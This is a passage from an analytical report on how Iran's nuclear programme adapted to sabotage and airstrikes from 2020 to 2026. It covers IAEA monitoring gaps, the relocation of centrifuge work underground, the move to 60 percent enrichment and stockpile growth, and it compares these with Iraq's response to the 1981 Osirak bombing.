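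The two sides did not agree on new cameras until December 2021, which left a gap of nearly six months in camera coverage. Iran soon moved the work anyway, telling the agency on 19 January 2022 that it would produce rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints between rotor sections, at Isfahan instead of Karaj, according to Israel Hayom's *IAEA Iran moves centrifuge parts production out of disputed site* (2022). A European diplomat said that the move addressed a "security concern" and that the new site was "better protected", quoted in The National's *Iran stops using nuclear site after attack says UN watchdog* (2022).

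Machines from Karaj also went to Natanz. According to the conflict research organisation Crisis Group, the IAEA finished installing cameras in a new workshop there on 12 April and removed its seals from the machines, which Iran said would start operating on 13 April. *UN watchdog installs new cameras at Iran centrifuge workshop*, an Associated Press story reproduced by Webjosh, places the workshop at the underground Natanz site. Iran announced its Isfahan workshop seven months after the attack and opened the Natanz one less than ten months after it. Both moves were much faster than the project at Pickaxe Mountain, probably because machine tools can be moved by truck and Iran already had space for them.

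These relocations were hardening and perhaps dispersal, but only partly concealment. Iran told the IAEA where the work was going and allowed cameras at Natanz, but it withheld the recordings. Its envoy said the agency would not receive them until Iran resumed full compliance with the nuclear deal.

### Why a monitoring gap stays open

Inspectors have "continuity of knowledge" when visits, seals and cameras give them an unbroken record of a stock of material or equipment. This lets them work out how many rotors a workshop should have today from how many it had last time. If there is a break in the record, they can count only what is still there.

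For centrifuges, the sum that inspectors need is simple:

Unaccounted for = made − installed − in declared storage − broken

Inspectors can count the installed and stored centrifuges at any time, and perhaps examine the broken ones. But they cannot go back and observe production they missed, so only Iran sees how many centrifuges it makes during a gap in monitoring.

In a hypothetical case, a workshop that can make up to 300 rotors a month goes unmonitored for six months, so it could have made up to 1,800. When inspectors return, they find 1,000, which matches the state's records. Up to 800 more could be somewhere else, and recounting the 1,000 would not rule that out. Purchase records, leftover raw materials and wear on the machine tools might narrow the range, but the state supplies most of this evidence and would presumably falsify the paperwork if it were hiding rotors. New cameras would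 stop the uncertainty from growing but would not reduce it.

Uranium is somewhat easier to account for after a gap in monitoring, because inspectors can weigh it and compare what went into a plant with what came out. They need access to the material to do this, and the method doesn't work for centrifuge parts that have never touched uranium.

The Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* quotes Grossi as hoping that the new cameras at Karaj would help the agency "put the story back together". That was realistic only for periods that had left evidence. Even if Iran had handed over every recording it held, the agency would still have lacked the destroyed camera's footage and any footage from between June and December, when no camera was running.

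A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges as well as a site and uranium, so if inspectors could account for every centrifuge Iran had made, they could be fairly confident that none were running in an undeclared tunnel, even without searching the tunnels. The gap in monitoring weakens that assurance. The Institute notes that Iran made all of the 6,000 centrifuges mentioned above outside IAEA monitoring, and infers that it could secretly install a few thousand more in the mountain. If Iran also manufactured the 6,000 within the year in which it deployed them, it was making about 500 a month and could make 3,000 in six unmonitored months. These figures show how many centrifuges Iran could have hidden, but they aren't evidence that a secret plant exists.

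By June 2026 the IAEA could give no information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges. It attributed this to its lack of access to the workshops since February 2021, four months before the attack on Karaj. The gap therefore began before the attack, though the attack and the dispute over cameras made it worse. *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025), published by Chatham House, a London research institute, says the agency admitted the month before the 2025 bombing that it had already lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's programme. Chatham House adds that negotiators have to rely on their own countries' intelligence when they have no agreed facts to start from.

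### Bargaining and an old habit of digging

Iran used access as a bargaining chip both before and after the attacks. It promised to release the footage if the nuclear deal was restored, which gave Western governments a reason to restore it. The offer shows that secrecy was not Iran's only aim. In September 2021, those governments dropped a planned rebuke at the IAEA's board after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*.

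The same pattern appeared in 2025, when Britain, France and Germany were preparing to restore United Nations sanctions through the snapback procedure. Iran signed an agreement with Grossi in Cairo on 9 September, setting out how inspections could resume. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 15, 2025* (2025) describes this as a probable attempt to delay or prevent the sanctions. Iran then offered full access to Natanz in return for a six-month delay, according to a media report cited in the institute's *Iran Update, September 26, 2025* (2025). The sanctions returned anyway, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution in which it asked for a detailed account of Iran's uranium and centrifuges.

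Iran was digging underground before it knew of any sabotage. Fordow, its second enrichment plant, lies inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Western leaders revealed it in September 2009, and Iran told the IAEA that construction had started in the second half of 2007. The operators at Natanz did not yet suspect Stuxnet, so Fordow cannot have been a reaction to sabotage. Iran said it wanted a reserve plant because of threats to bomb Natanz, which is believable, although it had kept the plant secret for two years. The Institute also reported a smaller set of tunnels near Natanz in 2007.

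Iran might well have moved more of its programme underground even without sabotage. But it opened its assembly hall above ground in 2018, long after Fordow and Stuxnet, when it already knew how to build inside a mountain. It announced the underground replacement within about two months of the explosion, and it did not move the Karaj workshop until after the drone attack. Sabotage best explains the timing and choice of site for these two relocations. Reporting by the German broadcaster DW slightly weakens that explanation. DW says satellite images show construction at Pickaxe Mountain since 2020, and that it appears to have accelerated after the July explosion. If so, some work had begun before the explosion.

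### Iran's response to open attack

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. These open attacks were far more destructive than any of the sabotage, which had never stopped enrichment for long. The Institute counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges knocked out, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that, according to Iranian officials, the damage has stopped the country from enriching uranium.

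The IAEA suspended inspections on 13 June, the day the bombing began, and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Iran's refusals of access then prolonged the interruption. On 12 June, the day the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but they have still not seen the plant. In November 2026 the agency did not know its exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

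On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The law lets the Supreme National Security Council block inspections until certain security conditions are met, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Iran applied it selectively. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited none of the bombed facilities, but they had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged ones at least once, and the thirteenth was a power plant in early construction, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

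Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would allow more cooperation. Grossi replied that Iran could not make its obligations conditional. Iran also had a military reason to withhold information. Its enemies could use a truthful report on the bombed sites to learn which tunnels and machines had survived, and the IAEA's confidential reports regularly reach journalists. A government that wanted leverage in negotiations or was preparing to build a bomb would also have reason to stay silent, so Iran's silence is weak evidence of which motive mattered most.

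The greatest uncertainty concerns Iran's 441 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium, which would be enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's yardstick if Iran enriched it further. The agency and Western governments believed in February 2026 that most of it was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Much of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images from before the fighting showed a truck taking 18 blue containers into one of the tunnels, and the IAEA believes they held the uranium, according to Particle News' *IAEA says most of Iran's 60% enriched uranium likely stored in Isfahan* (2026). In early 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance and asked to check the contents, but Iran did not agree.

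The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped completely. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz by 3 March, and severe damage to a heavy-water plant later that month. Inspectors returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in the first days of June. Grossi told his board that month that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared uranium at the bombed sites (IAEA, 2026). The loss now covered nuclear material as well as centrifuges. If Iran has a secret plant, inspectors can no longer look for it by checking whether uranium has gone missing.

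Little had changed by December. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was the only site inspected in the previous quarter, and that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The IAEA aims to detect within one month if a state diverts enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, but it has not verified Iran's stock for nearly 18 months. *IRGC Deputy Says Iran's Missile and Air Defense Output Is 'Strategic'* (Khalil, 2026) reported on 6 December that fighting between the United States and Iran was continuing. The next day Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that there were no IAEA inspectors in the country, that Iran's leader had not authorised talks, and that Iranian experts would rebuild the damaged installations, according to the state broadcaster Press TV in *IAEA has no inspectors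 in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

Iran restricted inspectors far more after the open attacks than after the sabotage at Karaj, where cameras returned within six months. The size of the attacks may explain this better than their openness, and the return of sanctions gave Iran another grievance. Still, it seems very unlikely that Iran would admit inspectors to a bombed site as readily as it let them install cameras at Natanz in 2022, when the attacker had left both governments room to keep negotiating.

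Construction at Pickaxe Mountain continued throughout. CSIS says Iran finished a security fence, strengthened several tunnel entrances and dug faster between June and September 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security disagrees about the pace, and a note to its *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* calls a newspaper's description of increased activity after the strikes "hyped up". The Institute had reported the new perimeter in April 2025, before the bombing. The surge in CSIS's radar data began only in January 2026, seven months after the first open attacks and a month before the next. Iran may have been rebuilding what it had lost, or may have reached the stage of fitting out tunnels it had already dug.

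Israeli intelligence reportedly says that Iran moved centrifuges and parts into the mountain in the autumn of 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this. Its analysts saw constant building work, only construction vehicles and no increase in internal security, which suggests that the site was not yet ready to enrich uranium, though a tunnel can be used to store centrifuges long before it is ready to run them.

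### Whether hardening brought heavier weapons

Attackers went from an explosion in a workshop to drones, and then to the largest conventional bunker-busting bomb in the American arsenal. Fordow gives only limited support to the idea that Iran's hardening drove this escalation. According to CSIS, the plant was reportedly at least 80 metres underground, while the 30,000-pound GBU-57 bomb can reportedly penetrate 60 metres. The United States dropped 12 of them there in June 2025, aiming pairs at the same points above a ventilation shaft so that the second bomb would fall into the first one's crater. Fordow's depth clearly determined the choice of weapon. But Iran had begun the plant before it knew of any sabotage, so the hardening that led to the use of a heavier bomb was not a response to sabotage.

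Hardening doesn't explain why the attackers went to war either, since they also bombed buildings above ground. After the Karaj attack, Iran put an anti-drone cage around a building at Isfahan, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026). Israel apparently bombed that building in June 2025, and it was still in ruins the following January. The cage was a sensible response to the Karaj attack, but it was useless against bombing. Iran's growing stock of 60 percent enriched uranium is a likelier reason for the shift to war, because a drone strike on a workshop could not remove it.

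Pickaxe Mountain is a clearer example of hardening in response to sabotage. Iran announced the underground hall there because it believed somebody had sabotaged the old one. Sabotage with a small bomb or a gas leak would now be much harder to arrange. *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility* (Yeung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying in July 2026 that the United States would probably hit the area "pretty soon". *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (Trevithick, 2026) links construction at a specialised American test site in New Mexico to planning for such a strike.

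The mountain may also have deterred an attack. In early November Trump was still only declining to rule out a strike, according to Sputnik's *Trump Again Does Not Rule Out US Strikes on Pickaxe Mountain* (2026), although American forces had by then been fighting Iran on and off for eight months. CSIS attributes the hesitation to operational caution. The United States has few GBU-57s left, the tunnel entrances bend to weaken a blast, and nobody outside Iran knows whether the ventilation shafts offer a way in, as they did at Fordow. CSIS thinks the Pentagon may prefer to collapse the entrances with cruise missiles, as it did at Isfahan in 2025. That would probably not destroy whatever is inside, but Iran would have to dig to reach it.

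## How Iran raised enrichment after the attacks of 2020 and 2021

Moving workshops into tunnels protected Iran's programme but did not speed it up. The usual example of a target speeding up after sabotage is Iran's decision to enrich uranium to 60 percent, announced two days after the Natanz explosion of 11 April 2021. Iran had already raised enrichment from under 5 percent to 20 percent in January, after a nuclear scientist was killed.

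### The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and the December law

On 27 November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the suspected leader of a nuclear weapons project that Iran had ended in the early 2000s. Iran blamed Israel. Neither Israel nor the United States commented, but unnamed American officials told the *New York Times* that Israel was involved, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law*. On 1 December Iran's parliament passed the Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions. The Guardian Council, a panel of jurists that can veto legislation, approved an amended version the next day.

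The law ordered Iran's Atomic Energy Organization to start producing 20 percent enriched uranium immediately, at a rate of at least 120 kilograms a year, and to meet any peaceful demand for uranium enriched above 20 percent. Within three months, the organization had to start running at least 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, a second-generation model, and 164 of the more powerful IR-6. It had to reach 1,000 IR-6s within a year of the law's ratification. If sanctions relief did not come within two months, the government had to end all inspections beyond those in its basic agreement with the IAEA, so access shrank in February 2021. Officials who refused to carry out the law faced criminal penalties, according to the translation in NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*.

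Fassihi and Sanger (2020), in *Iran Moves to Increase Uranium Enrichment and Bar Nuclear Inspectors*, describe the law as a response to the killing of Fakhrizadeh. The Arms Control Association says only that the killing "likely accelerated" it, which fits the dates better. On the day he died, Iran Times' *Majlis votes to require 20% enrichment* (2020) reported, without mentioning him, that parliament had already voted for a bill with the same 120 kilograms and the same numbers of centrifuges. The law became less demanding after the killing on at least one point, since the bill would have required the 1,000 IR-6s to be running by April 2021 and the final law allowed until December.

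The killing also damaged no enrichment plant, so the move to 20 percent cannot have been an attempt to make up lost production. It was retaliation, or pressure for sanctions relief, or both. The government had lobbied against the law, which President Hassan Rouhani called harmful to diplomacy, but Foreign Minister Zarif promised to implement it, according to The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*. Salehi, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization, complained that parliament had provided no money, and the government was still delaying in late December, according to Esfandiari's *Iran's Government Delays Implementation Of Law* (2020). On 31 December Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich to 20 percent at Fordow to comply with the law, according to Tasnim's *Iran Nuclear Chief Unveils Plan for Enrichment Activities* (2021). Production began on 4 January 2021.

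### From the explosion to the first 60 percent uranium

The explosion at Natanz hit a tunnel carrying both the main and backup electricity cables, so thousands of centrifuges lost power while spinning at full speed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Iran nuclear talks are moving ahead, despite Israeli attack*. As they slowed, their rotors would have passed through the resonant speeds that made Stuxnet destructive. Iranian officials gave very different accounts of the damage. Deputy Foreign Minister Araghchi said that 60 centrifuges might need replacing, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Alireza Zakani, the head of parliament's research centre, said that several thousand were damaged or destroyed, according to the Associated Press (2021).

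On 13 April Iran told the IAEA (2021) that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent at the pilot plant, a small, apparently undamaged research facility above ground at Natanz. The plant already had two cascades of advanced centrifuges enriching uranium to 5 percent, so Iran could reach 60 percent by changing how it fed and connected them. Parliament's speaker, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, said production began just after midnight on 16 April, according to the Associated Press. Inspectors confirmed this the next day, when Iran declared a level of 55.3 percent, according to the IAEA. Samples taken on 22 April showed up to 63 percent.

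The promise of 1,000 extra centrifuges is harder to match to actual machines. Araghchi said they would have 50 percent more capacity, according to the International Crisis Group. *Iran's Newest Nuclear Steps Won't Make Up for Delays Caused by Explosion* (Misztal and Ruhe, 2021), a brief for the pro-Israel research group JINSA, took them to be IR-6s. If so, the December law had already ordered the same number. Iran had also told the IAEA, on a form dated 9 April, two days before the explosion, that it planned to add 1,024 of the old IR-1s at Natanz. In the six weeks after the explosion, Iran first reported only one other addition to the main plant, four cascades of IR-4s totalling 696 machines, according to the IAEA. By 24 May it had not begun to install these IR-4s, the 1,024 IR-1s or a planned cascade of IR-6s, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic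 of Iran* (2021).

Four years later the main plant had only three cascades of IR-6s, or roughly 520 machines, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Rouhani had said that IR-6s would replace the damaged IR-1s, but all 30 original cascades were running again with IR-1s, as were the six more that Iran had planned before the explosion. Iran had put most of its IR-6s inside the mountain at Fordow. At Natanz, IR-2ms expanded the most, from six cascades to 39. Natanz therefore grew by far more than 1,000 machines, but mostly not in the way Iran had announced in April 2021.

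### How much work remains at 60 percent

Counting the unwanted atoms that centrifuges have removed exaggerates how much of the work is done, because the last few atoms are harder to separate out. Engineers use a measure called separative work, which starts by giving a kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The work needed is the total value of what comes out of the centrifuges minus the value of what went in:

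Work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their fractions of uranium-235. Making a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium takes about 193 units of work if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, a common assumption. The table compares enrichment levels by the work needed per kilogram of uranium-235 in the product.

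| Enrichment level | Unwanted atoms removed, as a share of those removed by 90 percent | Work done, as a share of the work to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 86 percent | 67 percent |
| 20 percent | 97 percent | 89 percent |
| 60 percent | 99.6 percent | 97 percent |

Misztal and Ruhe give similar figures for work: roughly nine-tenths of the enrichment work is done at 20 percent, and reaching 60 percent takes about five percent more. Iran Times gives 80 percent at 3.5 percent enrichment and 97 percent at 20 percent, but it counts atoms, as in the middle column.

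Misztal and Ruhe conclude that going to 60 percent was less significant than it sounded. It was a small part of the whole task, but enriching uranium from 60 to 90 percent takes less than a quarter of the work of enriching it from 20 to 90 percent. The step therefore matters a great deal once a country has enough of the material for a bomb. In April 2021 Iran had only about 55 kilograms of 20 percent uranium, and Misztal and Ruhe estimate that one weapon requires more than 155.

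### Retaliation, bargaining and an existing plan

Iran's leaders said they were raising enrichment because of the sabotage. Rouhani called 60 percent enrichment "an answer to your evilness". Zarif wrote to the UN Secretary-General that Iran's nuclear measures would now take "a significant upward leap", according to USIP. But Araghchi also said that the uranium was for medical isotopes, and Iran had earlier mentioned nuclear-powered ships, though its navy had none. The three European parties to the nuclear deal replied that Iran had no credible civilian need for the uranium.

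On 22 February, seven weeks before the explosion, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, said that Iran would not stop at 20 percent and that "we may even increase enrichment to 60%", for nuclear propulsion and other uses, according to Iran Watch's *Iran to Increase Uranium Enrichment to 60% If Needed* (2021). In the same speech he complained that the United States had withdrawn from the 2015 deal and praised the December law. The explosion cannot have given Iran the idea of 60 percent, but Khamenei had spoken only of a possibility, and no order to begin is known from before 11 April.

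The American withdrawal in 2018 is the best explanation for the longer trend. Iran first broke the deal's 3.67 percent enrichment limit in July 2019, enriching to about 4.5 percent in response to renewed American sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association. It was also adding faster centrifuges before the explosion, so it evidently did not need sabotage as a reason to expand. In March 2021 it started two more cascades of IR-2ms and its first cascade of IR-4s at the main plant, and on 10 April Rouhani ordered a cascade of IR-6s into operation.

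The talks in Vienna gave Iran a reason to act within days. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told The Christian Science Monitor that the attack was partly an attempt to deprive Iran of its leverage in the talks. Rouhani seems to have seen it the same way, since he told his cabinet that the enemy had wanted Iran to negotiate empty-handed and that "our hands are full". A day later he offered to stop 60 and 20 percent enrichment if the other parties returned to the deal. The government spokesman described the step as a quickly reversible show of technical ability, which fits this reading.

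Domestic politics also encouraged Iran to raise enrichment. Hard-liners wanted the negotiators to come home, and Khamenei overruled them. A dramatic nuclear step may have made it easier for him to keep the talks going, though this is a guess. Qalibaf, who announced the first production before the Atomic Energy Organization did, was a possible candidate in the June presidential election. Zakani had called the country a "paradise for spies", and Misztal and Ruhe add that the government wanted to save face after its security services had failed so badly.

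The way Iran ran the centrifuges supports the idea that it was demonstrating its ability to enrich uranium to 60 percent. In *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) points out that when Salehi announced a production rate of 9 grams an hour, he also said that Iran meant to cut it to 5. Iran probably planned the cut because it wanted to feed the waste from the 60 percent stage into another cascade, which had limited capacity. That cascade would make 20 percent uranium, for which Iran had a real civilian use in a research reactor. SIPRI concludes that showing it could make 60 percent uranium mattered more to Iran than having any. It interprets the choice of 60 percent as a message that Iran had gone as far as it could without making weapons-grade uranium.

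In the first five weeks, Iran produced 3.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60 percent, or about 4.4 grams an hour, close to Salehi's lower figure. This contained 2.4 kilograms of uranium. At that rate, Iran would have needed more than a year and a half to produce enough for one bomb by the IAEA's measure, which is too slow for a government in a hurry to build one.

Iran changed the way it ran the pilot plant's cascades on 21 April and again on 10 May, and for part of that time enriched uranium from 5 percent to 60 percent in a single stage, skipping the usual intermediate step at 20 percent. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) says Iran was probably learning lessons it could use to make weapons-grade uranium. Iran could have diluted or exported the uranium under a new deal, but its engineers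 would have kept what they learned.

### A setback in the short run

Analysts compare the damage with the response by estimating Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the weapon itself would take another 6 to 12 months, according to Misztal and Ruhe. Breakout time differs from the time left in the net-delay formula because it assumes an all-out effort to make that uranium, which Iran had not begun. American intelligence agencies still judged in April 2021 that Iran was not doing the key work needed to make a nuclear device.

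Misztal and Ruhe estimated that the expansion announced on 10 April would have cut Iran's breakout time to one month, and that the explosion lengthened it to about three, roughly its length the previous November. Iran's new measures did not immediately shorten it. Enriching to 60 percent added no uranium to the stock, and the pilot plant was so small that making a bomb's worth of 60 percent uranium there first would have lengthened the breakout to nine months. Iran also could not quickly build 1,000 IR-6s, because it had not recovered from the July 2020 explosion at its centrifuge assembly hall. This is the best evidence that the earlier sabotage was still slowing Iran down, since it limited Iran's response to the later attack.

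They reached their figure of nearly two months by assuming that the explosion had stopped all 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz. Inspectors found on 24 May that Iran was feeding uranium into 15 of the 30 IR-1 cascades, three of the six IR-2m cascades and both of the IR-4 cascades. From these numbers, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated the shortest possible breakout at 2.3 months, against 1.75 if there had been no explosion. The difference is little more than two weeks, although the Institute calls it a month in its summary and warns that the true breakout time might be longer. The Institute also inferred that the idle cascades had been destroyed, which is plausible, but a cascade can also be idle because it has no electricity.

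On both estimates, Iran was further from a bomb in late May than it would have been without the explosion, so JINSA was right about the short run, though it probably overstated the setback. Israeli press reports of a nine-month setback do not necessarily conflict with this. Misztal and Ruhe interpreted nine months as the time needed to rebuild the plant, and Iran could have used Fordow for a breakout in the meantime.

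### More uranium and more highly enriched uranium

In the weeks after the explosion, Iran enriched uranium to a higher level but produced less. The Institute found that output of low-enriched uranium at the main plant fell by at least half. Making 60 percent uranium also used up part of the existing stock. Between 17 April and 3 May, Iran fed 100.2 kilograms of 5 percent uranium hexafluoride into the pilot plant's cascades and got back 2.0 kilograms at 60 percent, 3.5 kilograms at 20 percent, and 92.2 kilograms at 2 percent or less.

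The table shows both quantities up to the bombing of June 2025. The weights count only uranium, and the 60 percent column covers uranium stored as hexafluoride. The 2023 figures come from The Media Line's *Iran’s Enriched Uranium Stockpile Surpasses Accord Limits, UN Watchdog Reports*, and the May 2024 figures come from an Associated Press story in the Jersey Evening Post. The 60 percent figure for late 2024 comes from a speech by Grossi, reported in Iran International's *Iran is only non-nuclear armed state enriching uranium to 60%, IAEA says* (2025). The total for that quarter and the February 2025 figures come from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025). The rest come from the IAEA's own reports.

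| Date | Uranium enriched to 60 percent (kg) | All enriched uranium (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2021 | 2.4 | 3,241 |
| May 2023 | 114.1 | 4,745 |
| May 2024 | 142.1 | 6,201 |
| Late 2024 | 182 | 6,604 |
| 8 February 2025 | 274.8 | 8,294 |
| 17 May 2025 | 408.6 | 9,248 |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 | 9,875 |

The last row is an estimate that relies partly on how the plants had been running, as the IAEA explains.

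Iran's total stock of enriched uranium roughly tripled over the four years, while its 60 percent stock grew more than 180-fold. Iran produced more than half of the 60 percent uranium in the last few months of that period. On 5 December 2024 it began feeding 20 percent uranium instead of 5 percent into two linked cascades of IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow, which raised output of 60 percent uranium there to over 34 kilograms a month. This drew down the 20 percent stock, which fell by 332 kilograms between February and May 2025 while the 60 percent stock rose by 134 kilograms.

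Total output had also grown by then. From February to May 2025 the main Natanz plant produced 2,671 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to under 5 percent, up from 336 kilograms in the same months of 2021, when the explosion occurred. Part of the 2025 output came from uranium that Iran had already enriched to 2 percent, so the plant's capacity had not grown quite eightfold, but the growth had clearly more than made up for the damage.

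JINSA's yardstick of 20 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium also works for 2025. If the waste at Fordow contained 5 percent uranium-235, the 350 or so IR-6s making 60 percent uranium were doing about 140 units of separative work a month. Turning 35 kilograms of 60 percent uranium into 20 kilograms at 90 percent takes about 45 units, with waste at 20 percent. Those machines alone could have done it in about ten days, plus whatever time Iran needed to rearrange the cascades. In the spring of 2021, JINSA had estimated that the whole programme would need three months. By this measure, Iran had more than made up for the explosion before the open attacks of June 2025.

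### How much of the stock to attribute to the sabotage

Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium grew after the explosion, but much of the growth depended on decisions that Iran took long afterwards. The pilot plant, where Iran began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, had made about 159 kilograms by May 2025. Fordow had made about 292 kilograms, all since November 2022, 19 months after the explosion. The pace also varied in ways that the explosion cannot explain. Between May 2023 and May 2024 the stock grew by only 28 kilograms, about as much as in the preceding three months.

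The failure to restore the 2015 deal probably mattered more to this later growth. Rouhani had said that Iran would stop 60 percent enrichment if the deal came back into force, and the talks resumed after the explosion and reportedly reached the drafting stage the following week. If the talks had succeeded, Iran might have given up its few kilograms of 60 percent uranium, and analysts would remember the move to 60 percent as a bargaining tactic.

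If Iran would have begun enriching to 60 percent within six months anyway, the explosion added only about 13 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, at the production rate of spring 2021. If it led to all of the pilot plant's output but not to the later decision to use Fordow, it added 159 kilograms. If Iran would otherwise have stayed at 20 percent, the explosion accounts for all 441 kilograms. That last possibility is hard to believe after Khamenei's speech in February, but it can't be ruled out. The dates and Iran's own statements link the explosion to the start of 60 percent enrichment, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

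## Why some attacked programmes grew and others stopped

Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Iraq then secretly built a much larger programme, while Syria bulldozed the ruins and never rebuilt. Iran never gave up after an attack, so its case alone cannot explain the difference. Iraq is a better starting point because it faced two years of covert sabotage before the 1981 bombing.

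### Covert sabotage of Iraq's reactor

In 1976 Iraq signed a contract with France for a research reactor called Osirak and a smaller training reactor. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, the other metal that can fuel a nuclear bomb. Israel first asked France to cancel the sale, then leaked warnings to the press, and finally turned to sabotage and assassination, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. On 6 April 1979 explosions hit the warehouse in La Seyne-sur-Mer where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, attributes the explosions to Israeli agents and reports damage to the cores of both reactors. (He places the plant near Toulouse, probably a slip for Toulon, the port next to La Seyne.)

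Israel also assassinated a leading scientist in 1980, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints a history by the US National Security Archive. Reiter says only that Israeli agents may have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme, an Egyptian in Paris and two Iraqis.

The sabotage delayed Iraq's reactor only slightly. The core survived, the foreign companies kept delivering despite threats and bombs at their offices, and by June 1981 the reactor was almost ready to start. But the sabotage may have reduced Iraq's freedom of action. The encyclopaedia article *Operation Opera* reports a claim that threatening letters made several French technicians resign, and says that after the 1979 explosions France added a clause to its agreement requiring French supervision. Under the final terms, French staff were to stay until 1989, which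 would have made it harder to misuse the reactor.

There is also no sign that the sabotage made Iraq speed up. Saddam Hussein repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that he wanted a bomb, and in December 1979, by Reiter's account, he ordered his scientists to build one in defiance of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which Iraq had promised not to. But before June 1981 Iraq had no organisation, staff or budget dedicated to building one, according to *Making difficult problem worse*. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* describes the programme as "basically drifting". Saddam had made things worse by jailing two senior scientists, one for alleged links to an outlawed party and the other, Jafar Dhia Jafar, for complaining about the arrest.

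Iraq hardened the Osirak site. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment, describes earth banks and camouflage against air attack, and an intense effort to buy blast-proof doors, explosive detectors and a perimeter alarm system. The sabotage in France may have had little to do with this. Iranian jets had bombed Osirak in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, though they caused only minor damage, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The CIA had also heard an unconfirmed report that Muslim extremists had attacked the site.

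### The bombing and the secret programme

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel acknowledged the raid and called it self-defence. Iraq's response is therefore evidence about the effects of open attack, although writers often cite it as evidence about sabotage of every kind.

Saddam brought Jafar back to work in September and told him, according to Reiter, that Iraq could not hold off the Israelis "without something to deter them with". That month Iraq set up a secret weapons programme with its own organisation and staff, ample funding and a clear mandate from Saddam, according to *Making difficult problem worse*. Reiter says the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it.

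The staff figure is easier to believe than the cost figure. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, reports that the CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. But Albright, who took part in the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, puts the cost of all the enrichment work at "more than $1 billion". Enrichment was the core of the programme, so either the other $9 billion of the reported total went mostly to buildings, weapon design and overheads, or the total is too high. In either case, the programme grew enormously.

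Iraq looked for a replacement reactor, but nobody would sell it one, so it turned to enriching uranium, mainly by electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). EMIS sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector. The United States had used it to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later declassified much of the technology. According to Albright, EMIS was attractive to a country that had just lost its supplier because the physics was in open literature, the main equipment was not on export-control lists, and Iraqi workshops could make the prototypes. Its drawbacks were high cost and slow development.

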